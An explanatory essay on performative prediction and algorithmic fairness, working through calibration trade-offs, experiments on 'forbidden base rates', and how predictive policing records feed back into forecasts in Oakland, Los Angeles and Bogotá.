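# Predictions That Change the Base Rates They Predict, and Whether Fairness Norms Deny Facts

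## Base rates, calibration and the charge against fairness norms

A performative prediction is a prediction that influences the outcome it predicts, usually through decisions that people base on it. When a video site predicts that a visitor will like a clip, it puts the clip at the top of the page, where the visitor is more likely to click on it. When a traffic service reports that a road is empty, drivers take that road and fill it. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that any economic forecast with enough authority and reach would change the activity it described, and that economists therefore could not forecast with theory and statistics alone. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces the problem from Morgenstern to machine learning, whose standard theory until recently assumed that a model's predictions do not affect the data.

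Critics of some anti-discrimination rules hold that these rules make people deny, hide or ignore true statistical facts about groups. That accusation seems simplest when predictions don't affect those facts. If a prediction helps produce the figures that people later cite to defend it, it is less clear what the rules require anyone to deny.

### The terms

A base rate is the share of a stated group to whom a stated outcome happens in a stated period. An invented example is "Of the people this court released last year, 40% were back under arrest within two years." "That group is dangerous" is not a base rate, because it names neither an outcome nor a period. These details matter because arrests and offences are different outcomes, and released defendants and all defendants are different groups. Much of the trouble in later cases comes from treating one as the other.

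A score is calibrated if, among the cases it gives a probability of x, the outcome occurs in a share x of them. For example, it should rain on about thirty of a hundred days with a 30% forecast of rain. When comparing groups, researchers ask for calibration within each group separately. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) explain why in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. If a score of 60% corresponds to different actual risks in two groups, a judge who knows this has an incentive to treat two people with the same score differently. But a calibrated score may not distinguish between individuals within a group. A score that gave each person their group's base rate would be calibrated, but it would not help a judge distinguish who in the group is likely to reoffend.

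A fairness norm is a moral or legal rule that limits how group membership, or group differences in outcome, may enter beliefs, statements or decisions. Cao and Banaji (2016), in *The base rate principle and the fairness principle in social judgment*, mention two legal examples: American courts have rejected base rates as a way to determine guilt, and the European Union has banned insurance premiums that depend on gender. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* also covers fairness complaints that involve no comparison between people, but the dispute here is about comparative fairness.

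### Why a calibrated score makes unequal errors

Suppose a score predicts whether a person will commit an offence within two years, and it takes only two values, 20% and 60%. The numbers in this example are invented. Groups A and B have 1,000 members each. Half of group A and a quarter of group B get the high score. The score is calibrated for both groups, so 60% of the high scorers and 20% of the low scorers in each group go on to offend.

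| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Scored 60% | 500 (300 offend, 200 do not) | 250 (150 offend, 100 do not) |
| Scored 20% | 500 (100 offend, 400 do not) | 750 (150 offend, 600 do not) |
| Base rate | 400 of 1,000, or 40% | 300 of 1,000, or 30% |
| Harmless people scored high | 200 of 600, or 33% | 100 of 700, or 14% |
| Offenders scored low | 100 of 400, or 25% | 150 of 300, or 50% |

A harmless member of group A is more than twice as likely as a harmless member of group B to get a high score, and offenders in group B are twice as likely as those in group A to get a low one. This happens without anyone rigging the score, and in both groups exactly 40% of high scorers are harmless. But group A has twice as many high scorers, so it has twice as many harmless people with high scores. It also has fewer harmless people in total, so a larger share of them get high scores.

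Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the formula behind this. Write p for the base rate, PPV for the share of high scorers who do offend, FNR for the share of offenders who score low, and FPR for the share of harmless people who score high. Then

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

The false positive rate is 0.4/0.6 × 0.4/0.6 × 0.75, or 33%, for group A and 0.3/0.7 × 0.4/0.6 × 0.5, or 14%, for group B. If PPV is equal across the groups but p differs, the false positive and false negative rates cannot both be equal.

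Kleinberg and colleagues proved that when two groups have different base rates and prediction is imperfect, no score can meet three conditions at once. The conditions are that the score is calibrated within each group, that people who have the outcome get the same average score in both groups, and that people who do not have it also get the same average score in both groups. Chouldechova showed a corresponding result for a high/low classification. If the base rates differ and the PPV is equal, the groups must differ in their false positive rate, their false negative rate or both.

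*An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (Elzayn and Goldin, 2026) shows how large the unfairness must be when a score is calibrated over the whole population. It adds miscalibration by group to the gaps in average score between people from different groups who had the same outcome, weighting each part by how many people of both groups it concerns. The total always equals the score's mean squared error multiplied by the difference between one group's share of the people who have the outcome and its share of those who do not. In the invented example, the error is 0.19 and group A makes up 57% of offenders and 46% of harmless people, a difference of 0.11, so the total is about 0.02. Since the score is exactly calibrated in each group, all of that total comes from the gaps in average score. A more accurate score would have a smaller total, so accuracy and fairness, measured this way,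 rise together, even though fixing one particular kind of unfairness can reduce accuracy.

A court could also keep its calibrated score and set a separate decision cut-off for each group. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that this can equalize error rates. The score would mean the same thing as before, but two people with the same score could be treated differently, which many people also find unfair. Which inequality to accept depends partly on what the score is for. A false positive in a detention hearing jails a harmless person, whereas one in a screening test may only trigger a second look. The dispute over COMPAS, a risk score used in American courts, was largely about which of these measures to use.

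### The charge, and the evidence for a taboo

Put as an argument, the charge against fairness norms runs like this:

1. Two groups differ in how often some outcome occurs.
2. A calibrated prediction reports the difference.
3. A fairness norm forbids people to state the difference, or to use it in decisions.
4. So the norm requires people to deny a fact.

Premise 3 combines a ban on acting on a statistic with a ban on acknowledging it, but the first can exist without the second. An insurer may be allowed to publish its claims by gender but forbidden to use them to set prices. Getting from "you may not act on this" to "you must deny this" takes a further argument, and whether such an argument succeeds is a question for after the cases. It is also an empirical question whether people place some statistics off limits and, if they do, whether they dispute the numbers or only object to their use.

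Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) tested this in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*. They used the term "forbidden base rates" for statistical generalisations that a good statistician would not hesitate to use in a calculation but that deeply offend a religious or political community. They did not address how accurate any such generalisation is. In one experiment, 199 undergraduates read about an insurance executive deciding whether to sell home insurance in six towns. In three of the towns, 10% of houses were damaged by fire or break-ins each year; in the other three, less than 1% were. Some students read nothing about race. Others read that the high-risk towns were 85% Black and the low-risk towns 85% White, and the researchers later added a version in which the high-risk towns were 85% White. All the students had first answered a questionnaire on racial attitudes, which the researchers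 used to classify them as racial liberals, moderates or conservatives.

The mention of race mainly affected the liberals' answers. On a nine-point scale, their agreement that the company should charge the same price everywhere averaged 6.6 when the risky towns were mostly Black. The next highest average in any condition was 4.9, among moderates who read the same version. Liberals supported equal prices less when the risky towns were White. Conservatives' answers did not differ significantly between the Black and White versions, which counts against the rival idea that they would use the figures as an excuse. After students learned what the executive had decided, liberals who read about an executive refusing to insure the mostly Black towns were the angriest group.

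The reasons people gave are the most informative evidence on whether fairness norms deny facts. Liberals agreed more strongly than the other students that the company should not use the statistics, whether or not they were true, and that charging different prices was wrong, whether or not it was profitable. But they were no more likely than the others to say that the statistics were inaccurate or that equal prices would make more money in the long run.

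In a second experiment, 330 participants acted as the insurer and set a fire-insurance premium for a homeowner in a zone of Columbus, Ohio, where one house in a hundred suffered fire damage each year. The company's accountants advised charging $1,000 in that zone and $100 in the safest one; a single price for the whole city would have been $430. Some participants then learned that the risky zone was 70% Black and the safest 10%, and could change their price. In this group, 27 of 52 liberals lowered it, as did 9 of 40 moderates and 2 of 48 conservatives. The average cut was $190 among liberals and $22 among everyone else. Eleven people raised their price, nine of them conservatives. Liberals who had unknowingly used the race-linked figure also reported stronger intentions to attend African American cultural events and a rally for racial equality, which Tetlock and colleagues interpreted as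 an attempt to restore their moral standing.

This is decent evidence for premise 3, at least as a description of a norm that many people hold, but weaker evidence for the conclusion. The scenarios supplied the risk figures and gave no reason to doubt them, so they are a weak test of how people treat a disputed statistic. The premiums were also imaginary, so nobody had to pay them. Later, Cao, Kleiman-Weiner and Banaji (2019), in *People Make the Same Bayesian Judgment They Criticize in Others*, found that participants criticized the morals and intellect of someone who judged two people differently because of their groups, even though the two had behaved identically. Participants shared less money with that person and paid to punish them. Yet when asked for their own judgment, they gave the same one. If that is typical, the norm affects what people approve of in others more than it affects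 what they believe themselves.

### When the prediction moves the number

In the insurance scenarios, the houses burn at the same rate whatever the company charges. But many real forecasts affect the outcomes they predict, and the classic example is a bank run. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, the sociologist Merton (1948) imagined a Last National Bank that is solvent and doing well in 1932. A rumour spreads that it is insolvent. Depositors queue for their money, the queue alarms other depositors, and within two days the bank is ruined. Unlike Halley's comet, which Merton remarked keeps to its orbit whatever astronomers predict, a bank depends on what people expect of it. Once the bank has failed, whoever spread the rumour can cite the failure as proof.

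Merton was more concerned with race than with banks, and his main example was the white trade unionist of his day who wanted to keep Black workers out of the union because he believed the facts showed they were strikebreakers. Merton did not deny that many had broken strikes. He argued that the exclusion came first, and that thousands of Black workers, shut out of the unions and unemployed after the First World War, took the only industrial jobs open to them, which employers offered during strikes. As a test, he pointed to industries where unions had since admitted Black workers and Black strikebreaking had virtually disappeared. He gave no figures, and other things changed in those decades too, but it is the right kind of test because it shows what happens to the rate when people stop acting on the prediction.

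Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as one that starts out false, but the literature on performative prediction drops that condition. A self-fulfilling prediction is one whose use makes the predicted outcome more likely, and a self-negating prediction is one whose use makes it less likely (Merton called this the "suicidal prophecy" and set it aside). Either may come from a careful model with good data. A lender's default forecast, for example, may be right every year and still be part of the reason for the defaults. The bank run is therefore a slightly misleading guide to modern cases, because the rumour behind it started out false.

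Acting on a prediction can change a base rate in different ways, which affect the charge differently. A recording effect changes which events get recorded but not how many occur. If a forecast sends extra patrols to a district, they will log offences that would have gone unnoticed elsewhere, even if the residents offend no more than before. This bears on premise 1, because the groups certainly differ in recorded crime but may not differ as much in actual crime. In Kleinberg and colleagues' criminal-justice example, the positive cases are defendants whom the police arrest again, so a score could be perfectly calibrated to arrests and still be wrong about offending. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives a worked example with base rates of 50% and 30%, and likens the gap to the one in arrest data between policed and less-policed communities.

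A selection effect occurs when a decision changes whose outcomes can be observed, or who remains in the measured group. A bank learns whether the applicants it accepted repaid, but not whether those it rejected would have, so its later data may contain only approved loans, as Fybish and Susnjak (2025) point out in *When Predictions Shape Reality*. This mainly threatens Premise 2, because the bank can check its score only against the people it lent to, and calibration among them doesn't guarantee calibration among the rest. Premise 1 can also fail if someone quotes the borrowers' default rate as the rate for all applicants.

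An outcome effect changes how often the event itself occurs. A borrower who gets a high interest rate because of a high risk score has more to pay each month, and may default for that reason. The records and the calibration can still be accurate, so premises 1 and 2 can both be true. The doubtful step is the one from premise 3 to the conclusion. If using the forecast helps to create the difference between the groups, a rule against using it might shrink that difference, and changing a fact is not obviously the same as denying it. A defender of the charge can reply that a default with a social cause is still a default, and that a lender who must decide now faces the current default rates. The strength of this reply depends on the size of the effect, which varies a great deal between fields.

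Outcome effects also loosen the impossibility result, because that result takes base rates as given. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (Penn and Patty, 2026) models people who decide whether to comply with a rule based on how a classifier will treat them. Its scheme first randomises some classifications until the error rates match across groups, then adjusts the stakes, such as the size of a fine, until both groups comply equally often. Once the base rates are equal, equal error rates and equal PPV no longer conflict. However, members of one group may have to pay a larger fine than members of the other for the same classification. Changes in base rates also do not always help. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) cites work by Mishler and Dalmasso in which a model that was fair in training can become unfair once its use shifts the data.

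## Oakland: patrols decide which crimes are recorded

Police usually hear about a burglary because the victim calls them. But they find much drug crime by looking for it, so their drug records depend heavily on where they look. Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, used drug crime in Oakland, California, to see what happens when forecasting software is given such records. They concluded that the software predicts "future policing, not future crime".

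### Drug use and drug records

Nobody has a complete list of a city's crimes, so Lum, a statistician, and Isaac, a political scientist, needed an estimate of drug use that did not come from the police. They started with a synthetic population, a list of invented residents with the same mix of ages, races, incomes and home locations as the real city. According to Whitcher's column for the American Mathematical Society, Lum and Isaac then used the 2011 National Survey on Drug Use and Health to estimate how likely a person with each demographic profile was to have used illegal drugs in the past year. They randomly marked each invented resident as a user or a non-user, using that probability.

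The resulting map showed drug users all over Oakland. The estimated rate of use was about the same everywhere, and the number of users in a neighbourhood depended mostly on how many people lived there. But in the police records for 2010, drug arrests clustered in West Oakland and along International Boulevard, where most residents were non-white and had low incomes. These neighbourhoods had about 200 times as many drug arrests as areas outside the clusters.

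The survey-based map is imperfect because it assumes that people in Oakland use drugs at the same rates as similar people elsewhere, and because some people lie in surveys, though they have more reason to lie to the police. It also places each drug crime at the user's home. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* responds that about 65% of the recorded incidents involved possession and that most drug use happens indoors. That still leaves a substantial amount of dealing, which may well concentrate on certain streets, so drug crime is probably less evenly spread than the map shows. But only extraordinary clustering would produce a ratio of 200 to 1.

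Police records can certainly change this much when patrols move. Isaac's dissertation, *Human in the Loop* (2018), recounts what Golub and colleagues found in New York after police changed strategy in the 1990s. Arrests for possessing marijuana in public rose from 1,851 in 1994 to 39,212 in 2003. Such arrests rose from zero to 3,769 for the unit that policed public housing, but fell from 499 in 1995 to 57 in 2003 for the transit police. It is hard to believe that public marijuana use rose twentyfold in nine years, or that it almost vanished from the subway while it spread through public housing.

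### Running the forecast on the records

PredPol was one of the largest American sellers of predictive policing software, and one of the few to publish its algorithm. The method comes from models of earthquake aftershocks. It divides a city into squares and predicts the crime rate in each square r at time t as

predicted rate = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ)).

Here μ is the square's background rate, and the sum runs over the crimes police have already recorded there, at times tᵢ. Each recorded crime raises the forecast, and the increase fades at a rate set by ω. In the model, each crime triggers θ further crimes on average. PredPol's founders called the system race-neutral because it uses only the type, place and time of past crimes.

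The comparison with earthquakes is flawed because police detect drug possession mainly where they have officers, while seismologists detect earthquakes wherever they happen. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) quotes Haskins's explanation that for earthquakes "you have seismographs everywhere".

Lum and Isaac ran the published algorithm on Oakland's drug records to forecast each day of 2011. They divided the city into squares 150 metres on each side and counted how often the algorithm would have flagged each one for extra patrols. It mostly flagged squares in the neighbourhoods that already dominated the records. The patrols would have targeted Black residents at roughly twice the rate of white residents, and people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate. Yet estimated drug use was similar in all these groups. According to Whitcher, the estimate was slightly higher for white residents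 than for the others, at just over 15%.

As The Markup (2021) points out, the study did not use PredPol's actual predictions, and no Oakland officer went on patrol because of it. The forecast repeated a bias already in the records, but there was no feedback at this stage because the simulated patrols added nothing to those records.

Lum and Isaac then added feedback by assuming that officers would find more crime wherever the software sent them. For each day of 2011, they raised the number of crimes observed in the flagged squares by 20% and fed the additional crimes into the next days' forecasts. The predicted crime rate in the flagged squares kept rising further above the rate elsewhere. Part of this result follows directly from the assumption, and they chose the 20% rather than measuring it. But it was not obvious in advance that the gap would keep growing, because the algorithm gives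 less weight to older crimes. The gap grew because new patrols kept adding recent ones.

PredPol replied that it did not predict drug crimes. Mic's *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows* reports the company's reason, which is that police can enforce drug laws selectively in different neighbourhoods. This is a fair objection to treating the Oakland numbers as a description of PredPol's product, but it also concedes that the mechanism exists. Isaac disputes the claim itself, citing emails from 2012 and 2013 in which a PredPol lobbyist, selling the software to the San Francisco police, listed drug crime among the crimes it predicted. HRDAG replies that the researchers chose drug crime because a health survey offered a comparison, and that the feedback result does not depend on the survey. Even if the records started out representative, the extra discoveries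 would make them unrepresentative.

### The loop as an urn

A simulation with one city's data can't show how general the loop is or how far it goes. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2018), Ensign, Friedler and colleagues answered both questions with an urn model, a standard device in probability theory.

In a simple model, a police department has one officer to patrol two areas, A and B. The department keeps an urn with one ball for each crime on record, red for area A and black for area B. Each morning it draws a ball, puts it back, and sends the officer to the matching area. It adds another ball of that colour only if the officer discovers a crime. The share of red balls is therefore both the department's estimate of A's share of crime and the probability that the officer goes to A.

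Suppose first that crime is equally common in both areas, but the urn starts with 60 red balls and 40 black ones, perhaps because officers used to spend more time in A. The next new ball will be red with probability 60% and black with probability 40%. If it is red, A's share becomes 61/101; if it is black, the share becomes 60/101. On average, the new share is

0.6 × 61/101 + 0.4 × 60/101 = 60.6/101 = 0.6.

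The same calculation works for any split, so the expected share after each new crime equals the current share. Collecting more data will not correct the 60/40 split on average, however long the department continues.

The share in an individual run does drift, however. Each new ball matters less as more go in, and the share settles at a value that depends on the luck of the early draws. This value follows a beta distribution whose parameters are the starting numbers of red and black balls. With 60 and 40 balls, the share ends up between 50% and 70% in about 95% of runs. With only 6 and 4 balls, the average is still 60%, but B ends up with the larger share in about a quarter of runs. In either case the records look consistent with predictions based on the urn. If the officer goes to A on 60% of days and crime is equally common in both areas, 60% of the discovered crimes will be in A.

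Now suppose that the officer discovers a crime on 11% of visits to A and on 10% of visits to B. If the urn holds a red balls and b black ones, the probability that the next new ball is red is

0.11a / (0.11a + 0.10b).

The odds that the next new ball is red are the odds of drawing red from the urn, a/b, multiplied by 1.1. If the urn starts with equal numbers, the odds that the first new ball is red are 1.1 to 1, a probability of 52.4%, which matches A's share of crime, 11 of every 21. But once the urn reaches that share, the odds for the next new ball are 1.1 × 1.1, or 1.21 to 1, a probability of 54.8%. A new ball is always more likely to be red than a ball drawn from the urn, so the red share keeps rising. The difference in crime is counted twice, because it affects both where the officer goes and what she finds there.

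The proof that this ends at 100% relies on a theorem from Renlund (2010), in *Generalized Pólya urns via stochastic approximation*. Write x for A's share of the balls, and λA and λB for the two discovery rates. The expected change in x at each step is proportional to

(λA − λB) × x(1 − x).

Renlund showed that the share x in such an urn must settle where its expected change is zero, which here happens only at x = 0 and x = 1. Between those values, the expected change is positive if A has more crime, so x goes to 1, and negative if B has more, so x goes to 0. To apply the theorem, Ensign and colleagues added a fraction of a ball each time instead of a whole ball occasionally. *Almost sure and moment convergence for triangular Pólya urns* (2024) notes that Athreya proved convergence for urns of this type with random additions, so the result does not depend on that simplification.

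### How fast the share runs away

Ensign and colleagues illustrate the theorem with rates of 10% and 11%, and correctly conclude that the urn will settle on the area with more crime with probability 1. But this result describes the limit, and the urn can take a very long time to get close to it.

On any day, the expected number of new red balls is λA multiplied by the red share, and the expected number of new black balls is λB multiplied by the black share. In percentage terms, then, the red balls grow λA/λB times as fast as the black ones. If the urn starts with 50 of each, the expected path is

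B = 50 × (A/50)^(λB/λA),

where A and B now stand for the numbers of balls. With rates of 11% and 10%, the exponent is 10/11. By the time the red balls have multiplied a thousandfold to 50,000, the black balls have reached about 26,700. A's share is then only about 65%, after some 77,000 recorded crimes. One officer who finds a crime on roughly one day in ten would need about 2,000 years to record that many.

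If the difference in crime is larger, with rates of 2 to 1, the exponent is 1/2. When the red balls have multiplied a hundredfold to 5,000, the black balls have reached only 500. A has 91% of the balls after about 5,400 recorded crimes, though its true share of crime is 67%. A's share of the balls passes its true share of crime after only about 170 recorded crimes in the first example and 200 in this one, and then keeps rising.

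Individual runs vary around this path. *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* (Pemantle, 2007) gives the theorem that the number of red balls, divided by the number of black balls raised to the power λA/λB, converges to a finite, non-zero value that differs from run to run. With 50 balls of each colour at the start, chance in the early draws typically shifts the 65% in the first example by four or five percentage points.

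The same formula shows how long a bad starting record can last. Suppose the urn starts with 10 red balls and 90 black ones, although A has slightly more crime, again 11% against 10%. The theorem guarantees that red balls will eventually dominate the urn, but on the expected path the two colours become equal in number only after more than 600 billion recorded crimes. With rates of 2 to 1, it takes about 1,500. So the practical danger is that the old pattern of patrols persists when two areas have similar crime rates, and that the records exaggerate a real difference when the rates differ a lot.

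If areas A and B have equal crime rates, the statement "A has more crime than B" is false, even if police record more crime in A. If A's rate is twice B's, the statement is true, but "A has ten times as much crime as B" is false, even though a department's records could show that figure. A fairness norm against using patrol records to measure crime would not require anyone to deny either area's true crime rate, but a norm against saying that A has more crime would require people to deny a fact in the second case.

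### The Oakland figures in the urn

Ensign and colleagues also ran the urn model with figures from Oakland. They compared the region with the most recorded drug incidents, 609, first with the region that had the second most, 379, and then with a randomly chosen region that had 7. These counts set the starting numbers of balls. The survey-based estimates of daily drug incidents in the three regions were much closer together, at 3.69, 2.82 and 2.36 respectively. To match these estimates, the department should send its officer to the top region 56.7% of the time in the first comparison and 61.0% in the second.

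The researchers ran a 1,000-day simulation 1,000 times. In both comparisons, draws from the urn eventually sent the officer only to the top region. The change was small in the second comparison, because the top region started with 99% of the balls (609 against 7).

In these runs, each ball had a 1% chance of disappearing every day, because PredPol also gives more weight to recent crimes. This speeds up the loop because the urn levels off at roughly 350 balls instead of growing without limit, so a new crime on day 900 moves the share about as much as one on day 500. Ensign and colleagues report similar results without the rule, but the growth formula suggests a much slower process. If the two regions started with 609 and 379 balls, the top region's share would be only about 70% after 1,000 days.

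### Throwing away some discoveries

The urn model errs because it counts discovered crimes without adjusting for how often the officer patrolled each area. If she spends 90% of her days in A and 10% in B, she will find nine times as many crimes in A even when the areas have the same crime rate.

The correction that Ensign and colleagues propose is to discard some of what she finds. When she discovers a crime, the department adds the new ball only with a probability equal to the other area's current share of the urn. With a 90/10 split, it keeps 10% of the discoveries in A and 90% of those in B. If x is again A's share, the probabilities of adding each colour on a given day are

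red: x × λA × (1 − x)
black: (1 − x) × λB × x.

Both expressions contain x(1 − x), which cancels in their ratio. A ball that the department keeps is therefore red with probability λA/(λA + λB), whatever the urn contains at the time. With rates of 11% and 10%, that is 0.11/0.21, or 52.4%, so A's share of the urn eventually settles at 52.4% regardless of the starting balls.

A department could instead keep all its discoveries and give less weight to those from the areas it patrols most. Survey statisticians use the Horvitz–Thompson estimator to make the same kind of correction when they have sampled some groups more heavily than others.

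The correction discards many of the department's discoveries. With equal crime rates and an even split of patrols, the department keeps half of them, but with a 99/1 split it keeps only 2%. It therefore learns most slowly when its records are most lopsided, and it cannot learn anything about an area it never visits. The correction also doesn't remove bias caused by differences in how officers search. If officers in A search more people per hour than officers in B, they will discover more crime per visit even if A has no more crime. The corrected urn will then settle at the ratio of discoveries per visit, not the ratio of crimes.

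Ensign and colleagues tested the same idea on PredPol's algorithm without changing its internal workings. They trained it each day on the previous 180 days of incidents, chose the area to patrol at random in proportion to the predicted rates, and filtered the discoveries before adding them to the data. They ran each one-year simulation 300 times, with and without the filter. With the filter, the patrol rates fluctuated around the correct shares, though still with a lot of noise. Without it, they varied wildly between runs and did not settle at the correct shares, whereas the urn had moved steadily towards one area.

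### Crimes that residents report

Police records also contain crimes that residents report, and those reports can come from an area with no officer in it. Ensign and colleagues therefore distinguish discovered incidents, which officers find on patrol, from reported incidents, which reach the police in some other way, such as a 911 call. They give discoveries a weight of w and reports a weight of 1 − w. Suppose that officers discover crimes, and residents report them, at the true rate. If T is A's true share of crime, the expected change in A's share x is proportional to

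w(λA − λB) × x(1 − x) + (1 − w)(λA + λB) × (T − x).

The first term is the push from patrols, which always favours the area with more crime. The second is the pull from residents' reports, which draws the share back towards its true value, T. The share continues past T because the pull is zero there while the push is not. It can't stay at 100% because only the pull remains when x equals 1. It settles between T and 1, where the two terms cancel out, so reports weaken the loop without removing it.

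The formula gives these long-run shares for area A:

| Weight on residents' reports | Rates of 11% and 10% | Rates of 20% and 10% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 62% | 91% |
| 50% | 54% | 73% |
| 100% (the true share) | 52% | 67% |

Giving reports even a small weight greatly reduces the error when the areas are similar. More error remains when the areas differ, which, as Ensign and colleagues point out, is when a forecast would be most useful for deciding where to send patrols. For records that mix reports and discoveries, Ensign and colleagues filter only the discoveries and adjust the weight on reports from the area the officer did not visit. In their Oakland simulations, the shares then appeared to settle at the correct values.

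The lower rows of the table are probably the better guide for burglary and car theft, which victims usually notice themselves. Drug possession belongs nearer the top. The Oakland study therefore shows the loop in a type of crime that is especially prone to it, and its results don't justify assuming an equally strong loop for every crime that police forecast.

Reports also measure crime imperfectly. Isaac cites a study by Baumer and Lauritsen in which victims reported only 40% of non-lethal violent incidents and 32% of property crimes. Uniform under-reporting would not distort the comparison between areas, but non-white victims and male victims were less likely to report. Policing also affects reporting. Levitt found that in large American cities a 10% increase in officers per resident went with a 1.54% increase in the reporting rate for household larcenies. Desmond and colleagues estimated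 that residents of minority neighbourhoods in Milwaukee made 22,200 fewer 911 calls after police officers beat Frank Jude. More patrols could therefore raise or lower the number of reports, depending on how the officers behave.

### What the urn assumes

The basic model, with discoveries only, makes several assumptions:

- There are two areas and one officer, who visits one area each day.
- The department chooses the area at random, in proportion to its recorded crimes. PredPol instead flags the squares with the highest forecasts, which would concentrate patrols sooner.
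- The records contain only a count of crimes. They do not distinguish between types of crime, and old crimes count as much as new ones.
- Officers discover crimes at the true rate in both areas.
- The true crime rates never change. Patrols deter nothing, and they do not move crime from one area to the other.

The version with residents' reports also assumes that people report crimes at the true rate, wherever the officer goes.

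The model assumes that officers have no prejudice and find crime in exact proportion to how much there is. This assumption favors the software, yet the records still become inaccurate. If officers also looked harder in one area, the feedback loop would start with a larger error.

The assumption that patrols deter nothing has the opposite effect. If officers in A prevent some crimes there, A's crime rate falls as its share of patrols rises. The push in the urn depends on the difference between the two areas' crime rates, so it disappears once patrols have made the rates equal. A's share would then settle at that level rather than run to 100%, and the forecast would be partly self-negating. Determining whether patrols have this outcome effect requires evidence from the street, such as the field trials in Los Angeles and Bogotá.

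## Los Angeles, Bogotá and Baltimore: the policing loop tested

Los Angeles provides evidence from actual patrols. For over a year, a random draw each day determined whether an algorithm or a human analyst chose the places to patrol.

### Two maps in Los Angeles

Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, analysed arrests during a trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between November 2011 and January 2013. Brantingham and Mohler had co-founded PredPol, which sold the algorithm. Each day the algorithm and an analyst separately produced a map of twenty boxes, each 500 feet square. Officers received one of the two maps at random, without knowing that there were two kinds, and were supposed to visit the boxes whenever they had time to spare. The algorithm targeted burglary, car theft and theft from cars, which victims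 mostly report themselves, whereas Lum and Isaac later ran it on drug records.

In each cell of the table, the first number is for days with the analyst's map and the second is for days with the algorithm's map. The table counts only arrests of Black, Latino and White people. The algorithm's counts for North Hollywood are scaled up because the algorithm had fewer days there.

| | Foothill | North Hollywood | Southwest |
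|---|---|---|---|
| Arrests in the whole division | 1,016 / 1,092 | 1,614 / 1,531 | 2,840 / 2,702 |
| Black share of those arrests | 12% / 11% | 15% / 15% | 66% / 67% |
| Latino share of those arrests | 69% / 69% | 57% / 57% | 30% / 30% |
| Arrests inside the boxes | 33 / 61 | 34 / 57 | 102 / 208 |
| Black share of arrests in the boxes | 6% / 15% | 26% / 26% | 70% / 76% |
| Arrests per 100 recorded crimes in the boxes | 14.9 / 8.5 | 7.0 / 5.6 | 10.3 / 10.7 |

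Across whole divisions, the choice of map made no significant difference to the number of arrests or their racial make-up. Inside the boxes, there were roughly twice as many arrests on days when officers used the algorithm's map. But the algorithm's boxes had two to three times as many recorded crimes as the analysts' boxes, so arrests per crime were about the same in two divisions and lower in Foothill. Brantingham and colleagues conclude that the algorithm's boxes had more arrests because the algorithm sent officers to places with more crime.

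There is much less evidence on race inside the boxes. In Southwest, the Black share of arrests was six percentage points higher on the algorithm's days. A test across all three divisions found no significant difference, but with so few arrests it could easily have missed a real one. A 95% confidence interval for the Southwest difference, calculated from the counts, runs from 4 points lower to 17 points higher.

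A larger trial of the same kind still couldn't show that either map was free of bias, because it only compares one with the other. Suppose, using invented figures, that Black people would make up 40% of arrests if police treated everyone alike, but make up 60% under either map. The trial would find no difference. A shared bias is a realistic worry, since the analysts worked inside the same department and used its intelligence. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not show whether the arrests were already biased. They also had no data on stops and searches that ended without an arrest.

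The trial couldn't detect a feedback loop either. Such a loop works through crime records, and officers used the two maps on different days in the same streets. If Monday's patrols led to extra crime reports, those reports were available on Tuesday whichever map the officers received. Any feedback would therefore affect both sides of the comparison, and much of it would cancel out.

Later data show where PredPol's software sent police but do not include a comparison with analysts. Gizmodo found more than seven million of the software's forecasts from 2018 to 2021 exposed on the open web and analysed them with The Markup. The Markup's *The Disparate Impact of Predictive Policing Software* (2021) reports persistent differences in race and income between the neighbourhoods the software targeted and those it did not. But the targeted neighbourhoods may also have had more crime, and showing that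 the forecasts were wrong would require a measure of crime that does not come from the police.

### Victims who do not call the police in Bogotá

PredPol responded to the Oakland study by saying that its software used neither drug offences nor arrests. Crimes that residents report do pull the urn model back towards the true crime rates, but only if residents of every area report the same share of crimes. Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021), in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, examined what happens when that share differs between areas.

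The Bogotá figures come from a survey by the city's chamber of commerce, which asks roughly 10,000 residents whether they have been victims of a crime that year and whether they reported it. In the first half of 2014, the share of residents who had been victims ranged from 5% to 18% across the city's 19 districts, and the share of victims who went to the police ranged from 13% to 33%. Usaquén had the highest rate of victims and the lowest rate of reporting, which works out to 2.3 reported victims per 100 residents. Usme had half as many victims per resident but 3.0 reported victims per 100, so a ranking based on police records would wrongly place it above Usaquén for crime.

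Akpinar and colleagues then simulated six years of crime that matched the survey's rates. They generated the crimes with the same kind of aftershock model they would use for forecasting, so that a badly chosen model could not cause errors. Next they deleted crimes at random until the share left in each district matched the share reported according to the survey. They trained the model on about four years of data. For each of the following 189 days, it flagged the 50 one-kilometre-wide squares with the highest forecasts, about 6% of the city.

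When the model had data on every crime, it flagged about the right number of squares in each district. With only the reported crimes, it flagged on average 20% of the correct number in Usaquén and 126% in Kennedy, where victims reported 28% of crimes. The minimum level of actual crime in flagged squares was 2.7 times as high in the district of Rafael Uribe Uribe as in Kennedy. A simple moving average of past crimes produced similar errors, so PredPol's type of algorithm is not the cause.

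Akpinar and colleagues tried to correct for underreporting by dividing each district's forecasts by its reporting rate. This made the number of flagged squares about right in most districts, but they were often the wrong squares. Dividing by one rate raises every forecast in a district by the same factor, so it can't recover the missing crimes that would have distinguished one street from another. That would take separate surveys in hundreds of small areas. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) describes a cheaper check, which compares areas with others that have similar crime records, but notes that a divergence is not an estimate of missing crime.

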